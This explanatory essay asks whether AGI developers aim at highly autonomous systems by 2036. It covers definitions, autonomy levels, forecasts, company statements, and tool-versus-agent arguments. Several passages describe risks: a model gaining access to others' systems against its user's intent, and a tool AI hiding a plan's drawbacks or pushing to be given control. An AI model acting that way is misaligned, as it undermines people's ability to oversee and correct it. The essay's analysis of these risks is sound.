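# Whether AGI research aims at autonomous systems within ten years, and how that claim shapes the safety debate

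## What exactly is claimed when people say autonomous AGI is near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though researchers disagree on any more exact definition. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article. The idea was mostly speculative for a long time, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, now calls it a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations.

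Many papers, company documents and policy proposals start from a claim about this technology that sounds like one statement and contains three:

1. **The aim.** AI developers are trying to build general systems that are also highly autonomous.
2. **The date.** Such systems may well exist by the end of 2036.
3. **The consequence.** Planning for oversight should therefore start from that possibility.

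Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. Autonomy is how far it chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person directing or approving them. Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it.

Twenty-five researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, made an influential version of the whole claim in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. They wrote that companies were racing to create generalist systems that match or exceed human abilities in most cognitive work, and were working to make them autonomous. They were more guarded about the date. They did not know how long the missing capabilities would take, but asked readers to take seriously the possibility of powerful generalist systems "within the current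 decade or the next", which means by the end of the 2030s. The systems in this forecast are also less capable than the ones companies were said to be pursuing, since they outperform people "across many critical domains" rather than in most cognitive work. The researchers argued that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, an argument that requires only a serious possibility of such systems and so holds even with considerable doubt about the date.

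### How the three parts come apart

Researchers can be aiming for autonomous AGI and still be wrong about when it will arrive. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the goal of human-level intelligence back to the Dartmouth conference of 1956. Researchers have now pursued that goal for seventy years.

Autonomous AGI could also arrive within ten years without its developers aiming for it. A developer might train a general model to answer questions, with no plan to make it autonomous, and other people might then add the autonomy. Something like this happened on a small scale with GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues describe it as non-autonomous, but people quickly adapted it to browse the web, use software tools, and design and carry out chemistry experiments.

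Even if researchers aim to build autonomous AGI and succeed within ten years, its effects may still be manageable. Genewein and colleagues mention Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal technology". On that view, AGI could arrive on schedule, have effects about as large as those of the internet or the smartphone, and spread slowly enough for societies to adapt. Ordinary regulation, revised as problems appear, might then work better than plans drawn up years ahead for a system nobody has seen.

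Planning for oversight can be reasonable even if no AGI appears by 2036, just as buying fire insurance is reasonable even if the house never burns. The case for oversight also doesn't have to depend on a date. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) rests on the observation that people give up control as they hand more decisions to a system, which applies as much to a mediocre agent with access to a bank account as to a brilliant one.

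### Four definitions of AGI

Whether a near date for AGI is plausible depends heavily on what the term means. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Autonomy is part of the definition, so a system that did brilliant work but needed a person to approve each step would not qualify. Morris and colleagues object to the focus on economic value because some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and because law or custom may keep a capable system from being deployed and earning anything. They also doubt that OpenAI means to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

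Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, with the same computer access as a person who works remotely. It can work autonomously on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when a good employee would. This definition also requires autonomy, along with far more skill than a typical worker has.

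Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid. One side of it is performance and has five levels above "No AI":

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

The grid's other axis is generality, which is either narrow or general. A Competent AGI must at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and may be far better on some. A system could qualify without performing physical tasks or being deployed outside the laboratory. Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of the grid because they hold that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy", and they rate autonomy on a separate scale.

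According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) criticised the grid for treating generality as a yes-or-no property. The 2025 paper instead uses five degrees of generality. The fourth covers most human cognitive task domains and the fifth covers all of them. A forecast for the fifth degree could easily be years later than one for the fourth.

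*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It divides cognition into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests, and gives each ability 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% without this memory would still have a kind of amnesia.

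Hendrycks and colleagues test for planning but not for the ability to work alone. They give separate names to systems whose autonomy matters strategically. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely and acquire resources by itself, while "Recursive AI" can run all of AI research and development without human input. Either might come before or after AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds this approach ambiguous because it does not state whether a system that performs well only when someone prompts it would count as AGI.

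OpenAI and Amodei include autonomy in what they predict, while the definitions from Morris and colleagues and from Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out. Someone using either of those definitions could announce AGI without saying how long it works unattended.

### Levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues proposed a separate scale that runs from no AI to an AI that acts alone. They estimated which capabilities would make each arrangement on it likely to work.

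| Level | Division of work | Example from 2023 | Capability likely to make it work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Typing in a text editor | None |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task; AI does routine parts | Grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, only when asked | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
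| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | AI drives the work; the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | AI acts fully autonomously | Autonomous personal assistant (not yet possible) | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

A chatbot that answers questions is at level 2. A supervised coding agent is at level 3 if it settles the plan with a programmer and the two trade tasks, but level 4 fits better if it plans, edits and tests by itself while the programmer only reviews the result. A research agent that chooses its own experiments, runs them for days and reports at the end has the working arrangement of level 5.

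It may still not deserve the label. Morris and colleagues write that level 5 implicitly assumes a system that stays aligned with what people want without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. The table's last column is a prediction about what will work well, but people and companies can leave a system unattended long before it is that reliable.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) therefore treats autonomy as a design decision. In its running example, a user asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent handles this request at five levels of autonomy while the model's capability stays constant. The user's role changes with each level, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (The consultant here is the user, not the AI as in the table above.) On this scale, the chatbot's user is roughly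 an operator, the programmer who signs off changes is an approver, and whoever started the research agent is an observer.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will exist, ideally given as a probability for every year. Reports usually give only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the capability will exist. The median can be misleading for a question about 2036. For example, two forecasters could both have a median of 2041, but one who is very unsure might give a 40% chance by 2036, while one who is confident in a narrow range might give 5%. Headlines would report both forecasts as "AGI in 2041", even though their probabilities for the next ten years differ by a factor of eight.

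Genewein and colleagues give a reason to expect wide distributions. They estimate the yearly growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, by multiplying three yearly trends. Hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Over ten years, effective compute would then grow by a factor of 10 billion. If the true yearly rate were 5, the factor would be only about 10 million. Because errors compound like this, they write, the mean or median prediction may not be very informative for a decision-maker.

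Many forecasts are also conditional, often on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of autonomous AGI by 2036 on that condition, a 10% chance if governments or companies do slow development, and a 30% chance that they will. The unconditional probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. The forecaster could accurately report either 50% or 38%, but the conditional figure is often more useful for planning oversight, since the unconditional one may be low partly because the forecaster already expects the restraint being debated.

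A forecast may also be conditional on AGI arriving at all. If someone gives AGI a 60% chance of ever arriving, and a median arrival date of 2045 if it does, they give it a 30% chance of arriving by 2045. Quoting 2045 as their median without stating the condition would make them sound much more confident than they are.

### "AGI has arrived": September 2026

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported this as a claim that Astra qualifies as AGI. Brockman's fuller remarks were softer in The New Stack's account, which Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, described the term as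 a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X that "AGI has arrived". His post, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, named the Nvidia hardware behind Astra but did not define AGI. It was his second such declaration of the year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents. Neither declaration is much evidence of what AI can do.

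Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* assessed Astra on the two parts of OpenAI's definition of AGI, breadth and autonomy, and concluded that it moves further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. Neither score compares Astra with people across most paid work, which is the comparison the Charter's wording requires.

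The most disputed number comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that human testers solve almost without exception. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the standard setup, which discards that reasoning. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, said the result was not proof of AGI. Someone who uses Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI could accept the 99.9% and still deny that Astra is AGI, because keeping notes during a game is working memory, and GPT-5 lacked long-term storage in their assessment. That assessment predates Astra by eleven months, so it does not settle how Astra would score.

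Such declarations predate Astra. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models of the day were already AGIs, because generality is the property that counts. Morris and colleagues placed that definition at Emerging AGI, the lowest level on their scale, and OpenAI's labour-replacement threshold three levels higher, at Exceptional AGI. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree on every measurement of a system and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

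The same person can give both answers, depending on the threshold. After the September announcements, The Hornet, a newsletter for business leaders, separated four thresholds: reasoning, acting in the world, inner experience, and moral and social behaviour. Its writer judged that AI had met the reasoning threshold but had "a long way to go" on acting in the world, the threshold closest to autonomy.

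Some definitions put AGI much further off. METR's brief *AGI*, from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, uses the term for AI that automates nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, including complicated projects that last for months. Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher bar with "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A forecaster who uses that definition can put AGI decades away without contradicting Brockman. Forecasters' dates would be comparable only if they all used the same definition, such as METR's. Some disagreement would remain even then, because people also differ about how fast systems will progress from short tasks to months-long projects.

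## Do the leading developers aim at autonomous systems?

People can judge a developer's aim by what it says, what it trains and sells, and how it measures its progress. Each kind of evidence can mislead. A company can publish a mission statement without acting on it, and executives write it for investors and recruits as well as for the public. A product that customers pay for today may be a step towards AGI or simply a good business. Internal measurements are harder to dismiss because managers use them to run the company, though the company still chooses which ones to publish.

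It also matters whether an agent only carries out tasks alone after a person has chosen them, or chooses the tasks as well.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" and commits the company to "attempt to directly build" it. OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Another developer might then build AGI, but the goal would still be an autonomous system.

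OpenAI has since set goals with dates. In autumn 2025 it announced that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026. Its September 6 post *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. OpenAI said that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. People had still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, but the definition allows for some help because the intern works under human direction.

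OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is more loosely defined. OpenAI describes a system that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). Fortune (2026) describes one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. On the scale from Morris and colleagues, such a system would be at level 4 if a person guided its work and close to level 5 if a person only read the results. The change from "direction" to "supervision" may be significant, because a person supervising a system need not decide what it does next, but OpenAI may not have intended so fine a distinction.

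OpenAI's researchers already delegate a lot of work to coding agents, but mostly still choose what to work on themselves. Between January and August 2026, their use of these agents grew for every kind of research activity, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote, though this measure understates planning because a plan is much shorter than a program. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

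The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports what the researchers said they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These are large numbers even for a hypothetical question. OpenAI also tracks how often agents finish research tasks on their own, grouped by how many hours a person would need. This measures autonomy directly, and OpenAI treats a rising score as progress.

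In the same November post, OpenAI defined recursive self-improvement (RSI) as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems" and wrote that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". The disclaimer applies only to full RSI, since OpenAI's own account suggests that AI is already accelerating development at the company. In September it had written that rapid RSI was not necessarily worth pursuing, and that the decision should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. Yet it also called progress toward "aligned RSI" important for its mission.

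The most natural reading of these statements together is that OpenAI intends to build the automated researcher but has not committed to letting AI run all of AI development. Even this more limited aim involves a lot of autonomy. OpenAI could also reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI) without adopting it as a goal. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay OpenAI published in September that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could continue into RSI. He found this alarming and called for "extreme caution".

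On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of limit, a cap on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The cap would not directly limit autonomy, but OpenAI also wants developers to show that people can monitor a model before going beyond the first threshold, which would restrict autonomy that people can't monitor. OpenAI still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

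### Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "powerful AI" as able to work autonomously for days or weeks. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors that misaligned behaviour, such as a model gaining access to other people's systems against its user's intent, could have worse consequences as models become more autonomous. It also warned that using its own AI to produce future models could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and that new models might come too quickly for it to evaluate them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

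Anthropic describes using earlier models to help build new ones. That is stronger evidence of a goal than a list of risks, because companies also list risks they want to avoid, as airlines do when they tell investors about crashes.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing more strongly. He thinks Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. This is a commentator's summary, and Anthropic might well describe its plan in milder terms.

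Anthropic measures how far AI speeds up its research. *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes an amended version of the filing in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework by which Anthropic manages the risks of more capable models, so it serves more as a warning than as a goal. Watching for acceleration doesn't prove that Anthropic wants as much of it as possible.

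The same essay distinguishes two practices that people tend to conflate when they talk about RSI. The first is using AI to improve AI, which developers have long done, and the essay argues that there is no reason to treat this as sinister. The second is giving AI control over the development of its successors, with little or no practical human oversight, and the essay argues that governments should forbid it. The evidence on Anthropic fits the first practice. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei said in November that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. This rule implies that Anthropic expects to use each new model to help develop the next.

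### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a new team that would build systems for particular problems, mostly in particular domains, with "real restrictions on autonomy". He rejected the idea of a race to AGI.

Suleyman thinks nobody has solved the problem of containing and aligning a superintelligence that keeps improving, which every company and government would have to do again and again, forever. He had not met anyone with a reassuring answer. He expects a set of more focused systems to make the problem less severe while still delivering most of the benefits. His main example is Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which he says solved 85% of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s difficult challenge cases, compared with about 20% at most for human doctors. Such a system could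 outperform every doctor in the world while acting only when a doctor asked it to.

Suleyman also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, takes on part of their everyday mental load and gets things done. That plan is harder to fit within the limits, because such a companion would need very general abilities and at least some freedom to act. He doesn't say how much autonomy would be too much, so outsiders can't check whether Microsoft is keeping to the restriction. He also admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, which would put his approach under competitive pressure.

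Journalists read the announcement differently. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and quoted Suleyman calling acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission". Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the announcement as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in the race to build AGI. Both readings could be right. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, noted that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had put clear limits on what Suleyman could do. A new agreement loosened those limits nine days before his essay appeared.

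### The contract that depended on AGI

For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

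The Charter's definition was too vague to settle a question with so much money at stake. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Autonomy plays no part in this financial test, so a hugely popular chatbot could pass it. An AI scientist that worked alone for months would fail if the questions it worked on were unprofitable.

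The agreement of October 28, 2025, which OpenAI (2025) summarised in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, introduced a referee. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Several things still depended on the answer:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until AGI, as would the exclusive place of OpenAI's programming interface on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
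- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, however, would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI is achieved. The company could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

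In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. On April 27 OpenAI (2026) announced that they had amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence through 2032 would no longer be exclusive. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported this. By September, when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", OpenAI's payments to Microsoft apparently did not depend on whether it had achieved AGI.

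Both companies once took AGI seriously enough to write a clause about it into their contract. The clause's removal is weak evidence of whether OpenAI still wants to build AGI, because a company can pursue a goal and still prefer to avoid legal disputes over whether it has reached it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek

The other leading developers' stated aims concern generality or intelligence more than autonomy. Google DeepMind's researchers leave autonomy out of their definition of AGI. In an April 2025 post about AGI safety, the company wrote that AGI could arrive within the coming years, and treated the ability to plan and act autonomously as a result of combining AGI with agentic capabilities.

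Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter in July 2025 about "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with the vision of others in the industry who want to automate all valuable work. Like Suleyman's companion, Zuckerberg's assistant could still need considerable autonomy to be useful.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe, which is compatible with almost any kind of AI. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, said its only goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is AGI. None of these statements specifies how independently the system should act, and they are old enough that the companies' current products would be better evidence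 of their aims.

### Does "AGI research" mean these companies or the whole field?

The aims of a few companies don't represent those of everyone who works on AI, or even of everyone who has tried to build AGI. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Seth Baum counted 72 active AGI projects in their 2020 survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Most belonged to companies or universities, and many were small. The survey predates ChatGPT by two years, so it is now mainly useful as history. It shows that "AGI research" was once spread across many groups with different methods and purposes, and no single aim regarding autonomy.

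The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked a broader group about AGI for its 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research. It received 475 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. Most respondents (76%) thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, and 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages may not hold for AI researchers in general.

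The two results also concern different parts of the claim. Doubts about scaling are a reason to expect AGI later, or by another method, but a researcher can have them while working hard towards AGI. The answer about priorities concerns the aim, and is evidence against saying that AI researchers as a whole are trying to build AGI. Even so, about 70% of the respondents opposed halting AGI research until people have a way to fully control the resulting systems.

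A survey counts every researcher equally, but money and computing power are spread far less evenly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services in its 2025 agreement with Microsoft. No university could spend anything close to these amounts. Most AI researchers could therefore prefer other goals with little effect on what the richest companies build.

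The claim that AGI research aims at highly autonomous systems is largely right about OpenAI and Anthropic but too broad for the field as a whole. OpenAI has the clearest aim, with a definition, a date and a way of measuring progress. Anthropic's description of powerful AI and its use of models to build their successors suggest a similar aim. There is good evidence that Google DeepMind and Meta aim at very capable general AI, but less that they aim at high autonomy, and Microsoft says it wants to restrict autonomy. Even OpenAI's stated goal is a system that does research under human supervision, so it does not prove that developers want AI to act without oversight.

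## Does general AI have to be autonomous?

A developer that wants people to supervise its AI may still remove that supervision if it makes the product slower or less capable than a rival's. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system could in principle answer questions at a superhuman level without pursuing any goals. But they expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous, because supervising AI takes time and money that people would rather not spend.

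Much of this debate contrasts "tools" with "agents". A tool gives people information or advice, while an agent pursues a goal by acting. The terms are slightly confusing because agents also use tools, such as web browsers, but the distinction is useful.

### The case that agents will win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a detailed case for expecting agents. The "want" in the title is a metaphor for the pressures on people who build and buy AI.

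Customers mostly want results rather than advice. Someone who opens a navigation app wants to reach the destination and would happily skip the driving. Branwen concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents. His premise that customers want results is weaker where people want to decide for themselves. A patient choosing between surgery and radiotherapy wants excellent advice but probably doesn't want an AI agent to book the operation.

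Human approval takes time, and this delay matters more as AI gets faster. Branwen illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up the other steps can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. So if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even infinitely fast software could only double the firm's speed. Suppose an AI system takes nine hours to do a task, and a person then takes one hour to review the result. Dropping the review would save only 10% of the time. If the AI becomes 90 times as fast, it needs six minutes, and dropping the review makes the whole task eleven times as fast.

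A slow check may still be useful if it catches mistakes. Branwen argues against this using "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. As the programs improved, people left most of the play to them, and from about 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* gives a counterexample. In 1980 US warning computers falsely reported that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. These people had evidence that the faulty computers lacked, whereas a chess player has no information about the position that the program lacks. Human approval is probably most useful in cases like the missile alarm.

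Acting can also make a system more intelligent. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a material melts, to within 1% of the possible range. It would need about 100 measurements at random temperatures. If it can choose each temperature after seeing the last result, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only seven. For a precision of 0.1%, it would need about 1,000 random measurements or ten chosen ones. In general, the number of random measurements grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, while the number of chosen ones grows only with log(1/ε). Branwen cites this kind of result for algorithms that choose their own training examples. He also cites the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional level by learning to predict moves in human games but became superhuman by playing against itself.

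His more abstract argument is that an agent can always imitate a tool by only giving answers. The best agent should therefore never be worse than the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

These examples show that some freedom to act helps a system learn, but this freedom is much smaller than the kind people worry about. AlphaGo played its practice games inside its developer's computers, and the finished program could have served as an adviser to a human player. A person can take each melting-point measurement and type in the result. Genewein and colleagues discuss AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that combines prediction with planning, and cite work showing that the predictor could in principle provide most of the agent's intelligence. If that is also true of practical systems, developers could get most of the intelligence without the agency.

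Competition is the hardest of these pressures to resist. Even if most people preferred tools, somebody would use agents, and in a market or a war the others might have to follow. Failures don't necessarily make people give up automation. The trading firm Knight Capital lost over $400 million in under an hour in 2012, when faulty software placed orders faster than its staff could work out what was wrong. High-speed traders still didn't go back to having people approve every trade. Rules that bind every competitor can do more to reduce the pressure. Airlines compete fiercely, but none can gain an edge by flying without pilots, because regulators require all of them to carry pilots.

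Developers might end up with agents even without these pressures. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wishing for it, and that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven and more like an agent. This prediction concerns training that rewards success at hard tasks, so it may not hold for a system that learns in some other way.

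### A drug project with an adviser and with an agent

Suppose a small company wants a compound that blocks an enzyme in a dangerous bacterium. In each round of the search, AI picks 50 compounds, a laboratory makes and tests them, and the results guide the next choice. The laboratory needs ten days per round, the AI needs a few minutes, and the search takes 20 rounds. (These are made-up round numbers.)

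If the AI is an adviser, a chemist reads each proposal, checks it for hazards, places the order and enters the results. This takes perhaps two hours but adds three days per round because the chemist is busy with other things. An agent would order the compounds itself. As a compromise, the company could have the chemist set a budget and a list of permitted reactions in advance, and the agent would ask for approval only when it needs to go beyond them, say in four rounds.

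| Arrangement | Laboratory time | Waiting for the chemist | Whole search | Search plus six years of safety tests and trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | 200 days | 60 days | 260 days | 2,450 days |
| Agent within limits | 200 days | 12 days | 212 days | 2,402 days |
| Agent without approvals | 200 days | 0 days | 200 days | 2,390 days |

Removing the chemist's approvals shortens the search by 23% but the whole project by only 2.4%. The laboratory is then the slowest part of the search, and faster AI can't speed it up much. Genewein and colleagues note that experiments run at the speed of the physical world when nobody can simulate them precisely enough, as with biological organisms.

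People also keep the most important decisions in all three arrangements. They decide which disease to target, which side effects are acceptable, and whether to give the compound to volunteers. Regulators then decide whether anyone may sell it. The agent could prepare the paperwork for these decisions, but the company would gain little by letting it make them, even if the law allowed it.

The chemist's reviews might even save time. Some compounds glow, for example, and can cause false results in tests that measure light. If the chemist notices this and an agent wouldn't, the reviews make up for the time they take once they have prevented six wasted rounds.

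But if the company could replace the laboratory with a one-hour simulation, the search would take 20 hours with an agent and about 61 days with an adviser, which is 73 times as long. The pressure to remove people should therefore be greatest in work done entirely on computers, such as programming, and much weaker where experiments or legal approvals take most of the time.

### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AGI, for assuming that AGI would be an agent. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His model of a safer system was Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them and shows the best one, but has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. In his account, tools and agents both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given their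 data. A tool then explains the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution.

However, having a person read the plan is not enough. *Tools versus agents* describes a tool that is asked to prevent human suffering and returns two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. Anyone would reject the first, but few people would find one harmful step in a plan of 10,000 steps. Branwen cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary may leave out a serious drawback or make the plan look as attractive as possible. People are also likely to check less as they come to trust the tool.

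*Tools want to become agents* describes another way the arrangement could fail. The best plan uses the owner's resources as effectively as possible, including the AI itself, so a tool could honestly recommend that its owner let it run the project.

Karnofsky answered several other objections. If a tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why, and people could drop particular reviews once these had gone well for a while. If developers wanted the tool to improve itself, they could stop the process after a set number of rounds and would still have a tool. His answer about people who build agents to gain power was less reassuring. He thought they would probably ignore any theory of safe goals too, so stopping them would require security measures. He may be right, but he concedes that a good tool doesn't prevent anyone else from building an agent.

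Language models have partly confirmed Karnofsky's view that execution is a separate step, since the same model can advise or act depending on the software around it. Unfortunately, this also means that adding execution is as easy as leaving it out.

### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed thinking of superintelligence as "comprehensive AI services" instead of the usual single rational mind with goals. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a chip, and then stops. Together the services could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services, so the generality belongs to the whole collection. In the drug project, one service would propose compounds, another would predict their toxicity and a third would schedule the laboratory, but none of them would have the goal of getting the drug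 to market.

But somebody has to connect the services, and a company would like to automate that work too. If a planning service assigned tasks to the others for months until the drug was ready, the collection would effectively be an agent. A defender of Drexler could reply that the planner can also have a budget and a deadline, and that people can inspect what passes between services more easily than what happens inside one large model. That would make the collection easier to supervise, but the company would still have to choose to do so.

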